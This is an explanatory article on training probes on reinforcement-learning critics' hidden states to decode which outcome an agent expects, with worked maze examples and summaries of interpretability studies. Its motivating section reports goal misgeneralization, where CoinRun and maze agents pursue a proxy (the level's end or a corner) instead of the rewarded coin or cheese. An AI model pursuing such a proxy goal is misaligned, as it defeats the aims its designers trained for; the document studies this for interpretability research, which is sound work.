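# Probing a critic's hidden states for the outcome an agent expects

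## Critics, hidden states and probes

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to act in an environment by giving it numerical rewards. Many agents contain a critic, which is a neural network, or part of one, that estimates how much reward the agent will collect from its current situation onwards. The estimate is a single number, and different events, such as reaching a goal, collecting an item or winning a game, can produce the same one. To find out which event an estimate reflects, researchers train small models, called probes, on the critic's internal activations and check whether the probes can predict the event.

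### Reward, policy and value

At each step the agent receives an observation, updates any internal state it keeps and picks an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which in many tasks is zero at almost every step. The policy is the rule that turns the agent's state into an action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the agent's task as finding the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

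Most of the agents discussed below also discount later rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ (gamma) a little below 1, so that a reward soon counts for more than the same reward late. The value of a state *s* under a policy π is then

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\cdots \mid s_t=s,\ \pi\,\bigr]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that arrives now, $r_{t+1}$ the reward one step later and so on, and the expectation averages over everything that may happen while the agent follows π. (Some authors start counting one step later. That shifts every value by one factor of γ and changes nothing else.) Value belongs to a state and a policy together: a square next to a treasure has a low value if the policy walks away from it.

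A small maze will serve as the running example. It holds a gem worth 1 and a coin worth 0.9, and the episode ends when the agent picks up either. With γ = 0.9, a reward *d* steps away counts for 0.9 to the power *d* of its face value. The agent stands at a junction, with the gem three steps to the left and the coin two steps to the right:

- gem: 1 × 0.9³ = 0.729
- coin: 0.9 × 0.9² = 0.729

The value at the junction is 0.729 whether the policy goes left, goes right or picks a side at random. Later values do not distinguish the routes either, because they rise to 0.81 and then 0.9 on both. When the value reaches 0.9, the agent is either standing on the coin or one step short of the gem.

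In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) based a proof on a tie between branches. Their agent makes two choices in a row, and the best outcome available after each first choice is worth 2. The value at the start is therefore 2, which doesn't show which branch the agent will take. They concluded that no after-the-fact method can in general recover the outcome an agent was aiming at, and that this information has to come from records kept during training.

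Their example, however, stores values in a table, where each entry is just a number. A neural critic computes the value through layers of intermediate activations, which can differ between two states that have the same value. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) study a critic trained on a simplified version of Minecraft, and list as one of its limitations that it compresses everything about a state into one scalar. This compression is complete only at the output, so the hidden layers can still contain information that the scalar doesn't.

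### How a critic learns, and why the actor needs it

In any large environment the true values are unknown, so the critic has to estimate them from experience. Researchers let the agent act, collect a batch *B* of observations, attach a target $y_t$ to each, and adjust the critic's parameters θ to reduce the mean squared error:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{o_t\in B}\bigl(V_\theta(o_t)-y_t\bigr)^2$$

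One possible target is the observed return, the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. The other is the bootstrapped target $r_t+\gamma V_\theta(o_{t+1})$, which keeps the reward just received and replaces the later rewards with the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. The first requires a whole episode, while the second is available at every step (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

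Suppose the agent is three steps from the gem and later picks it up. The observed return is 0.729. Early in training, the critic might value the next square at only 0.5, so the bootstrapped target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. This target is too low, but it improves as the estimate for the next square improves, so accurate values spread backwards from the gem. Observed returns are free of this error but vary more from one episode to the next. Many systems mix the two. *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) describes a scheme in which the target adds up the stored rewards and uses the critic's estimate for the rewards that come after them.

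Squared error pulls the critic towards the average of its targets. If the agent reaches a gem one step away in half of its attempts, for a return of 0.9, and gets nothing in the others, the critic moves towards 0.45, a return that no single episode produces. Neither kind of target includes a label, such as "gem" or "coin", for the event that brought the reward.

The actor is the network, or part of a network, that chooses actions; many papers call it the policy network. It needs the critic because a raw return is a poor guide to whether an action was any good. A return of 0.6 is a success from one square and a failure from another. The critic supplies the standard of comparison, and the actor learns from the difference, the advantage, which in its one-step form is

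$$A_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

At the junction, a step towards either the gem or the coin gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0. A step into a dead end that leaves both objects one step further away gives 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.729, about −0.139, and training makes that move rarer. Most of the agents below use the critic only during training, but board-game programs that search ahead also use their value estimates during play.

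### Where the hidden states lie

A hidden state is the set of activations in a network's internal layers for a given input, including any memory the network carries from step to step. Where to look for the critic's hidden states depends on the design:

```
Shared trunk:    observation -> trunk -> actor head  -> action
                                      -> critic head -> value

Separate critic: observation -> actor layers  -> action
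                 observation -> critic layers -> value
```

In the first design, the actor and critic share most of their layers (the "trunk"), and each has only a short "head" of its own at the end. Training adjusts the trunk to reduce errors in both outputs, so if a probe finds the gem's position there, that information may be useful to the critic, the actor, or both. In the second design, the critic has separate layers, and anything a probe finds in them either came from the critic's training or was already in the observation.

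The two designs also lead to different information in the hidden states. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues compared them in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), using Procgen, sixteen arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. Once separated, the actor's layers tended to encode information relevant to choosing actions, while the critic's tended to encode values and how one state follows another. One measure was how well a pair of hidden states shows whether the two observations were consecutive. Relative to the shared trunk, it rose by 324% in the critic and fell by 96% in the actor.

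Even a separate critic can be probed in several places. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study that uses artificial agents to predict the actions of fruit flies, separately tested the actor's memory, the critic's memory, the layers just before each output and the raw observations. For one type of agent, decoding accuracy in the earliest time window was 0.579 from the actor's memory, 0.529 from the critic's memory and 0.500, no better than guessing, from the layers just before the value output. Because neighbouring parts of one agent can differ like this, it is too imprecise to say that "the network encodes it".

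### What a probe is

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method for image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in a model. The researcher freezes the trained network, runs it on many inputs, and records the activations *h* at one layer together with a label *y* for each input. A second, much smaller model then learns to predict *y* from *h*. No error signal from the probe reaches the network, so the measurement leaves the network as it was. A linear probe has the form

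$$\hat{y}=g(Wh+b)$$

as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes it. *W* and *b* are the learned weights and offset. The function *g* does nothing when the label is a number, and turns scores into probabilities when the label is a class. A nonlinear probe puts one or more hidden layers in place of *W*. It can pick up more complicated patterns, at the price that the probe itself may be working out the answer.

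Take a critic whose last hidden layer has only three activations (real ones have hundreds), and a probe for the label "the agent will pick up the gem". Suppose fitting has produced the weights 2, −3 and 0.4 and the offset 0.5. In one state the activations are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5:

2 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0

The logistic function, which maps any score to a number between 0 and 1, turns this score into a probability of 0.88 for the gem. In a second state, the activations are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.5, which give a score of −1.2 and a probability of 0.23. If the critic computes its value from the same three activations with the weights 0.6, 0.7 and 0.358, the first state's value is 0.48 + 0.07 + 0.179 = 0.729 and the second's is 0.06 + 0.49 + 0.179 = 0.729. A probe can therefore separate two states that the critic values equally, though whether this happens in trained critics is an empirical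 question.

A probe measures how easily information can be read from a layer, not how much the layer contains. Alain and Bengio stress that no layer can add information about the input that the layer before it lacked. Yet in ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, because the later layers had put existing information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Similarly, everything an agent's hidden state holds about the future was already in its observations, so the interesting result would be that a simple probe reads the outcome more easily from the critic than from those observations. The comparisons needed to establish this come later, with the fitting of probes.

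Two scores recur. For labels that are numbers, such as the distance to a goal, researchers mostly report R squared:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}$$

R² is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the mean. If the true distances are 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the probe predicts 3, 4, 5 and 8, its squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the mean gives a total of 20, so R² is 0.9. Perfect prediction scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and a probe that does worse than guessing the mean scores below 0.

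For classes the usual score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's "gem" predictions that are right) and recall (the share of actual gem cases that the probe finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Suppose the agent ends up with the gem in 20 of 100 test states, and the probe predicts "gem" in 25, of which 15 are right. Precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. Accuracy is 85%, only five points higher than that of a probe that always predicts "coin", whatever the hidden state. That probe's F1 for the gem is zero. With more than two classes, researchers often compute F1 for each class and take the average.

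### Two questions, and why people ask them

A probe may decode the expected outcome from a critic's hidden states even if the critic doesn't use that information to compute its value. (The next section separates the several meanings of "expected".) *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a representation can hold information that later computation never uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) reports a related gap in agents built on language models, where a linear probe recovers which action is worth more but the agent's choices do not reliably follow that ranking. To show that the critic uses the information, researchers have to change it inside the network and see whether the value changes accordingly.

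Interest in these questions comes largely from goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the cause as a proxy goal that encourages much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but different behaviour afterwards. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is a coin, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

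The critic was wrong too, as it assigned a much higher value to the end of the level than to anywhere else, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. Its values on the training levels could not have revealed this, because the coin was always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found the error by varying the two independently, but this method requires already suspecting what to vary.

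The actor and critic also went wrong in different ways. The critic's value was highest just before the end wall, but when the experimenters made that wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and passed through it in all 114 cases where it got there. A finding about one network is therefore weak evidence about the other, and some of the best-known work concerns the actor. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a maze agent from the same project that sometimes goes to the corner where the cheese lay in training instead of to the cheese. They measured the route the policy chose, not a value.

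## What counts as the outcome an agent expects

A probe learns whatever its labels record, and "the outcome the agent expects" can mean several things. Suppose that, after training has ended, someone adds a trapdoor to the left-hand corridor of the small maze. It opens at random half the time and ends the episode without a reward. The agent turns left towards the gem, as it did throughout training, the trapdoor opens, and the agent gets nothing. The critic never encountered a trapdoor in training and still gives the junction a value of 0.729, although the true value is now about 0.365. The label for the junction could be any of these:

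- the realised outcome, which is what happened in this episode (nothing)
- the outcome distribution, which is how often each outcome follows from this state under the current policy (gem 50%, nothing 50%)
- the presupposed outcome, which is what would have to happen for the critic's number to be right (for example, a gem reached every time)
- the actor's aim, which is the outcome its actions are steering towards (the gem)

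### How researchers make each label

Realised outcomes are the easiest labels to collect. The researcher lets an episode finish and labels its earlier states with what happened. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. One of their labels gives, for every square of the board, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never". They could assign this label only after watching the whole episode, and it can change from step to step, because each time a box is pushed off a square, the square's label switches to the next push. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) uses a coarser label of the same kind, which records which of four objects an agent will have consumed by the end. A high score on such labels shows that the hidden states carry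 information about what is going to happen, but a low score is harder to interpret because each episode shows only one of the outcomes the policy could produce. If the policy chooses the gem at random 70% of the time, no probe reading the junction can be right in more than 70% of episodes.

The outcome distribution removes this luck. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define it for a fixed policy as the probability that an event occurs within the next *L* steps:

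$$P\Bigl(\bigcup_{k=1}^{L}\, g(S_{t+k},A_{t+k})=1 \;\Big|\; S_t,A_t\Bigr)$$

Here *g* equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. A critic-like alternative sums the event's discounted occurrences, but Chung and colleagues point out that this sum can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability. To estimate the probability, the researcher restarts the environment *K* times from the same state and counts how often the event follows. This requires a simulator that can return to a given state. Small values of *K* give noisy labels. For an event with a true probability of 0.5, the standard error is 0.29 when *K* is 3, 0.125 when *K* is 16 and 0.05 when *K* is 100.

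*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) tested whether a critic ranks actions by their chance of success, estimating that chance from three continuations per action. The critic correctly ordered only 57% of the 195 pairs of actions with different estimates, but 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none. Noise in these estimates probably explains part of the difference, though the critic's values for the two actions were also very close in most pairs, with a median gap of 0.008.

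If neither the environment nor the policy is random, every continuation is the same, so one episode gives the whole distribution. Sokoban's rules are deterministic, and Chung and colleagues had their agents always take the most probable action, so the two kinds of label are the same in their standard experiments.

Whose policy the label describes also matters. *Represented but Not Used* labels each move in its grid task with the shortest remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map seen so far. A perfect navigator with the same map would travel that distance, so the label underestimates how far an agent that wanders will travel.

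For the presupposed outcome, ordinary training keeps no record at all. Yau and colleagues added one, which they call a belief map. Whenever the agent updates the value of an action, it also updates a table **H** of the discounted future visits on which that value rests. If both tables start at zero, they stay consistent:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\;R(s',a')$$

where *Q* is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and *R* is the reward for each later state and action. At the junction, the map for turning left has 0.729 at the gem, which is worth 1. The map for turning right has 0.81 at the coin, which is worth 0.9. Both products are 0.729, but the maps show where each came from.

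A belief map is useful here because it can differ from what will really happen. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed store of past games. Its map overstated how often drawing a card would make it go bust, and the agent stopped drawing too early. Playing the agent forward from the same hand would have shown the true frequencies but not the agent's error. The guarantee of consistency holds only for tables. Neural networks start from random weights, so their maps are approximations.

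Most critics come without a belief map, so researchers have to change the situation to work out what outcome a critic's value is based on. Naderi and colleagues edited the observations of their Minecraft-like game, adding and removing a diamond and the iron pickaxe needed to mine it. In 95.61% of the test states, the value was highest when both were present, so it depends on whether the agent can mine the diamond, not just on whether one is in view. This experiment compared inputs with the critic's output and read no hidden states, but it shows how to build the label for a probe. A probe that predicted that label well would show what outcome the critic's value is based on, even where the value is wrong.

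The actor's aim needs a definition that separates it from side effects. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would have made that action just as good for the agent. Suppose the maze has no coin, and a cat is asleep in the left-hand corridor. The agent goes left, wakes the cat and picks up the gem. If going right were guaranteed to produce the gem just as soon, going right would be as good, so the agent intended to get the gem. Guaranteeing that going right would wake the cat would not make going right any better, so waking the cat was a side effect.

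Experimenters can record a scripted agent's aim directly. The actors in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (2022) follow a sub-plan, such as going to a place, which the experimenters recorded at every step. Learned agents have no such record, so researchers have to base the label on what the agent chooses in altered situations. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs, which suggests that it had been heading for something yellow during training.

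Labels taken from an agent's choices describe its actor, and its critic may assign a higher value to a different option. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, an agent that chose among four candidate actions by majority vote succeeded in 56.9% of tasks. Its success rate rose to 70.4% when it instead tried each candidate for one step in a copy of the environment and took the one whose next state the critic valued most.

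### What a probe learns from single outcomes

Researchers usually have only realised outcomes, one per episode, and yet probes trained on them produce probabilities. To see why, fix a hidden state *h*, let *Y* be 1 if the agent ends up with the gem and 0 if it doesn't, and let the probe answer *q*. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-q)^2\mid h\bigr]=\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid h)+\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid h]-q\bigr)^2$$

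The probe does not affect the first term. The second term is zero when *q* equals the average outcome over all cases with that hidden state, which for a yes-or-no label is the probability of "yes". *Mixture density networks* (Bishop, 1994) gives this as a general property of networks trained with squared error, and adds that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classes, has the same effect. A real probe only approximates the average, because it has limited data and, if it is linear, can only output weighted sums of the hidden state's entries.

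The average outcome given the hidden state may differ from the true expectation given the full state. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) show that the two are equal under a condition they call representation sufficiency. They study language models solving mathematics problems, not the critics of reinforcement learning agents. *Y* is whether the final answer was right, and the full state $s_t$ is the problem plus all the reasoning written so far. They prove that the ideal probe outputs $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid h]$, and that this equals $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid s_t]$ if the hidden states $h$ keep everything in the text so far that bears on the outcome. They did not test whether this condition holds, and they warn that reading one token position at two layers may lose some of the relevant information.

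The algebra also applies to a critic, but the condition has to be checked for each one. Suppose two maze states produce the same hidden state, and the agent reaches the gem from one of them 90% of the time and from the other 10%. If the two states are equally common, the best possible probe outputs 0.5 for both. It will look perfectly calibrated, because the agent reaches the gem in half of the cases, but it will differ from the true probability by 0.4 every time. This would mislead someone who wants to know the agent's real chance of reaching the gem, but someone who wants to know what the critic's layers contain would learn that they don't separate these two states.

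The mixture also depends on how the researcher samples states. If the training set includes every step of every episode, long episodes count for more. If the agent wanders before failing, the extra steps from failed episodes will lower the average outcome wherever their hidden states overlap with those from successful episodes.

Subhnil and colleagues found that two probes of the same hidden states ranked solutions differently. They divided wrong solutions into those that became unrecoverable partway through and those that another attempt could still have corrected at every point they checked. In the larger of their two models, a probe trained on final outcomes scored a randomly chosen unrecoverable solution above a randomly chosen recoverable one with probability 0.76. For a probe trained only on wrong solutions, with outcome frequencies over many continuations as labels, the probability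 was 0.40, so it tended to rank the two groups the other way. The probes differed in other ways too, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. Still, a probe's ranking can't be attributed to the network until someone has tried another reasonable way of training the probe.

### Reading the scene or predicting an event

Predicting which of several visible goals an agent will reach takes more than perceiving where they are. In Sokoban, the current observation shows which square a box is on, but the direction it will next be pushed depends on what the agent goes on to do.

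The maze policy network studied by Mini and colleagues has channels that track the cheese wherever it lies, but the agent does not always go to it. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner, it reached the cheese in 71.4%. In the other 28.6%, a probe could locate the cheese perfectly and still be wrong about where the agent would go. Mini and colleagues report one maze in which the agent came within three tiles of the cheese and then headed for the corner.

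Prediction labels don't fully solve the problem, because the future can often be predicted from the present scene. Mini and colleagues predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy from three distances measured on the maze, without using the network's activations. A probe might only recover those distances. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, which studies language models that write stories. Hidden states predicted the type of event better than base rates did up to at least four events ahead, but beyond the next event they did not beat both of the main predictors that used only the text so far. The gains over base rates for later events may therefore reflect what any reader of the story could have guessed.

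The choice of event also matters. Chung and colleagues painted a random empty Sokoban square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. For the two agents without an explicit planning procedure, adding hidden states to the observation and action didn't improve the prediction. They explain that the agents may have ignored the blue square because it had no effect on reward. The result is weak evidence about outcomes that do affect reward.

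### Four hard cases

When an agent is equally drawn to two goals, some labels can lead a probe to predict an outcome that never occurs. Suppose the gem is at position −3, the coin is at +2, and the policy picks a side at random. A probe trained with squared error to predict the coordinate of the agent's destination will output −0.5, an empty part of the corridor. Bishop warned that the average of several correct answers need not be correct. Class labels ("gem", "coin") avoid this problem, and the probe then gives each goal a probability of 50%. They do need an extra class for episodes that end elsewhere, such as the maze agent's runs that reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

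If an agent tries to get a gem and fails, its aim is "gem" but its realised outcome is "nothing". A probe that predicts "gem" is wrong when scored against realised labels, though it may have decoded the aim correctly. Jung and colleagues separately recorded whether each event in their stories was attempted or realised. Attempts made up at most 2% of the events, too few to matter much, but a half-trained agent may fail most of the time.

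Random slips widen the differences between the labels. In one experiment, Chung and colleagues replaced the agent's action with doing nothing 25% of the time. If the same slips occur in the small maze (without the trapdoor), an agent that always walks to the gem three steps away arrives within five steps with a probability of about 0.90. A five-step label would therefore be "no gem" in about one episode in ten, even though the agent aims for the gem in every episode. The delays also lower the value of this route from 0.729 to 0.661. A critic trained before the slips began would still output 0.729, the value of an uninterrupted walk.

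The most demanding case is a goal that moves after training. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, so the cheese, the agent's destination and the source of reward were all in the same place. A probe fitted to these mazes could score perfectly by always naming the corner, and nobody could tell which of the three it had learned. When the cheese then appeared in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In these new mazes, a probe for the cheese's position would test only perception. The realised outcome is reaching the corner without cheese, and as far as its behaviour can show, the corner is also the agent's aim. It is unknown which outcome the critic's value estimate is based on in these mazes, because Langosco and colleagues examined the critic only in CoinRun.

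Probes therefore need training data in which the candidate labels disagree, and a little variation may not be enough. Langosco and colleagues also placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until that region was quite large.

### Whether a network can expect anything

One may object that a network doesn't expect anything, and that "expects" is just a name for a correlation. *Use and usability* (2026), a survey of how several sciences talk about representation, describes the loosest usage, in which any internal state that carries information about something represents it. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) sets a stricter standard, since smoke indicates fire without representing it. A representation should be able to occur when its object is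 absent and to be wrong, as when a piece of rope triggers the idea of a snake. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria that an internal state must meet before it is useful to call it a belief, and acknowledges that language models may have no states that meet them.

The experiments don't depend on the word "expects". They test whether the hidden states at this layer predict, on new mazes, how often the agent will reach the gem over a hundred continuations. The hidden states could do this whether or not the network has beliefs, so a reader who doubts that the critic expects the gem can still accept the result.

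The stricter accounts are still useful as a source of further tests. CoinRun's critic valued the end of the level just as highly without the coin, so its estimate can be wrong in the sense these accounts require. What the error was about is less clear, because when Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the image the value was most sensitive to, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The critic may have been responding to the wall rather than representing the missing coin.

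## What a critic has to encode and what it can discard

A critic can accurately predict how much reward is coming without encoding which event will bring it. Training allows this because the targets contain no label for the outcome. How much information about the outcome a real critic encodes depends on the network, the task and the details of training.

### How training could remove the outcome

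The argument for expecting to find nothing has four steps:

1. The hidden states affect the critic's loss only through the value it outputs.
2. The squared error is lowest when the output for each state equals the average target, which is the state's true value if the targets are observed returns.
3. A layer can therefore give identical activations to all states with the same value, and the layers after it can still output the right number. Merging these states costs nothing.
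4. If training also removes every distinction that doesn't reduce the loss, the layer will end up separating states by value alone.

A probe on such a layer couldn't predict anything that the value doesn't already predict. If we remove the coin from one copy of the small maze and the gem from another, the junction is worth 0.729 in both, so a critic of this kind has the same activations at both junctions. Any probe, linear or nonlinear, must therefore make the same prediction for both. If the two copies are equally common, it will predict the right object half the time.

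Garcin and colleagues define a representation (a mapping from observations to hidden states) as optimal if it allows the lowest possible loss and uses the fewest distinct hidden states among all those that do. Their example is an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. It observes the specifications for the current level, the parts on the line and the part up for inspection, then accepts or rejects that part. The agent gets a higher reward for correct decisions than for mistakes. The episode ends when no parts are left, or earlier if the agent accepts a defective part.

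The optimal actor needs only two hidden states here, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The optimal critic needs one for each possible value, and under perfect play the value depends only on how many parts are left. If each correct decision earns 1 and γ is 0.9, the value is 1 with one part left, 1.9 with two and 2.71 with three. The value doesn't depend on whether the current part is defective, so this critic's hidden states don't contain that information, and a probe for the agent's next decision would fail. Garcin and colleagues add that an actor limited to these hidden states could do no better than reject everything, since it couldn't recognise a good part and accepting a bad one would end the episode. A probe could recover the number of parts left without error, but that number can also be worked out from the value alone.

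### Why trained critics keep more than they need

The first three steps follow from the loss, but the fourth is an assumption about how networks learn. Some evidence for it comes from ordinary regression, where a network learns to predict numbers from a fixed set of examples. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks on six such tasks, including predicting a person's age from a photograph. When the target was a single number, the activations of the last hidden layer ended up close to a single line. The position on that line gives the prediction, and the activations can encode little else.

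*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (Rangamani and Unal, 2026) found the same pattern in several of the layers below the last one. It defines a collapsed layer as one that contains only information about the target, which is what the fourth step requires.

In both studies, the collapse depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Andriopoulos and colleagues found no collapse without the penalty, but a small penalty was enough to cause it. Accurate predictions don't require a collapsed layer, since Rangamani and Unal trained some driving networks with a penalty too weak to cause collapse, and these still reached low error on both training and test data.

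If the critic's last step is a weighted sum of activations, its hidden states can carry extra information in differences that the weights cancel, since these have no effect on the value. The three-activation critic described earlier gives a value of 0.729 to two states whose activations differ by 0.7, −0.6 and 0. The output weights for the first two activations are 0.6 and 0.7, so the differences contribute 0.42 and −0.42, which sum to zero. The loss does nothing to remove such a difference, though weight decay penalizes the weights that produce it.

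Neither study tested a critic. A critic's targets also keep changing as the policy improves, which may prevent it from settling into such a simple form. The training settings that Garcin and colleagues list for their agents include no weight decay.

Real critics differ in how many dimensions their hidden states use. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained separate actors and critics with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, on Atari games and simulated robots. They counted the dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the last hidden layer. In the game Phoenix, the critic's count stayed high even when the actor's collapsed. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, the critic's collapsed first. In most of the environments, the critic's count fell considerably after the policy had deteriorated and rewards had become rarer. *Understanding and Preventing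 Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly reports that agents developed more dimensions when they had a non-trivial prediction task, such as predicting values in an environment with rewards. A critic that seldom encounters rewards is therefore a poor place to look for outcome information. But the count doesn't measure what the dimensions encode, so a critic with a high count has room for outcome information but may not contain it.

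Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, studied critics for language models that solve mathematics problems. The critic's hidden states within one response had a median effective rank of 4.33. Effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions over which the variation is spread, so these states were compact but did not lie on a line.

The same critics also failed to separate states whose values differed. Li and colleagues estimated the true value at points within a response by letting the model finish it many times. The chance of success often changed sharply from one point to the next, while the critic's estimate barely moved. They trace part of this to the targets. The only reward comes at the end, without discounting, so every position in a response has the same target *R*. For a response with *T* positions, values $v_t$ and an average value $\bar v$, the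 loss splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss}=(\bar v-R)^2+\operatorname{Var}(v_1,\dots,v_T)$$

The second part is the variance of the values, so it penalises any variation within the response. If the values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the answer turns out to be right (*R* = 1), the loss is 0.25 + 0.06 = 0.31. A constant value of 0.5 would give a loss of only 0.25, although the rising values may be closer to the truth. If every state had many continuations, the average target for each state would still be its true value, but a long text hardly ever passes through the same state twice.

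Li and colleagues found the same flattening in FrozenLake, a grid maze with holes, where the value is the probability of reaching the goal. As they enlarged the maze without changing the training settings, the critic's values became smoother and less accurate. A probe may therefore fail to find an outcome because the critic has learned too little, rather than because it has compressed the information efficiently.

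The information a probe finds in a critic may be left over from the input rather than learned. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) tested untrained image networks. A probe could identify an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and ResNet-50. For shape and texture in one set of images, accuracy at that layer of AlexNet was above 60%, compared with 4.3% for guessing. It fell in later layers but stayed above chance. If the gem is green and the coin yellow, a probe might therefore tell them apart even in an untrained critic.

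The critic may also need this information to compute the value. To output 0.729 for a new maze, it has to combine the object's worth with its distance. Some layer must therefore represent both, in some form, before a later layer merges the two junctions. This is a reason to probe every layer, not just the last, where the pressure to keep only the value is greatest.

### When decoding a distance only repeats the value

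A probe can also succeed by recovering the value in different units. Suppose a maze has one goal worth 1 and no other reward, and the agent always walks straight to it. From *d* steps away the value is γ to the power *d*, so

$$d=\frac{\log V}{\log\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.9, a value of 0.729 means that the goal is exactly three steps away. A probe could decode distance from this critic with an R² close to 1 without showing anything beyond what the critic outputs. The value-only baseline, described in the next section, guards against this, but it has to be able to fit a curve because value doesn't fall linearly with distance. Moving from one step away to two lowers the value by 0.09, while moving from 20 to 21 lowers it by only 0.012. An error of 0.01 in the critic's output therefore shifts the calculated distance by about 0.1 steps near the goal and by 0.8 steps at a distance of 20. If a probe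 on the hidden states has a much smaller error than this at long distances, the hidden states contain information about distance that the output doesn't.

The formula fails when the value depends on more than one distance. If both a gem and a coin are present, a value of 0.729 can mean three steps or two. Chance also makes it fail. In the maze with the trapdoor, the true value at the junction is about 0.365, which the formula converts to 9.6 steps, although the gem is three steps away. When the agent slips 25% of the time, the value is 0.661 and the formula gives 3.9 steps, which is close to the average walk of four steps, although the distance on the map is three. Sokoban agents receive a small penalty for each step, which links value to remaining steps in another way. In Crafter, a survival game in which many different events bring reward, the value does not determine the distance to any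 one of them.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed earlier how a critic can learn to track the number of remaining steps when the goal is out of view. They compared two levels of Ninja, a Procgen game, where reaching the goal earns 10 and γ is 0.999. The agent completes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, so the opening states are worth about 9.76 and 9.51. Both opening views show the same arrangement of agent, platform and bombs against different backgrounds, and the correct action in both is to move right. The actor can therefore ignore the background, but the critic can be accurate on both levels only by using details that identify the level. Their critic did give the shorter level the higher value.

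Raileanu and Fergus then followed the critic's value through whole episodes. For a PPO agent trained on 200 levels, it rose in almost a straight line as the agent approached the end, as the true value does when γ is so close to 1. It did not rise this way for an agent trained on 10,000 levels. Between these extremes, training on more levels raised both the value error at the end of training and the score on new levels in most games. This fits their explanation that the critic can memorise the lengths of individual levels only when there are few of them. A separate critic's value still rose in almost a straight line after training on 200 levels, so the pressure to memorise comes from predicting values rather than from sharing layers with the actor.

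They inferred what the networks had encoded from the outputs and didn't probe the hidden states. A probe for remaining steps would probably do well on those 200 levels, but it would face both problems above. In Ninja the label is nearly a function of the value, and the hidden states may reveal it only by identifying the level. Testing the probe on levels that neither it nor the agent has encountered would expose the second problem, because a memorised background doesn't help predict the length of a new level.

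### What separate critics keep

Garcin and colleagues later measured the hidden states themselves, in the comparison of shared and separate layers described earlier. They trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and estimated the mutual information between the hidden states *Z* and various quantities *Y*:

$$I(Z;Y)=\sum_{z,y}p(z,y)\log\frac{p(z,y)}{p(z)\,p(y)}$$

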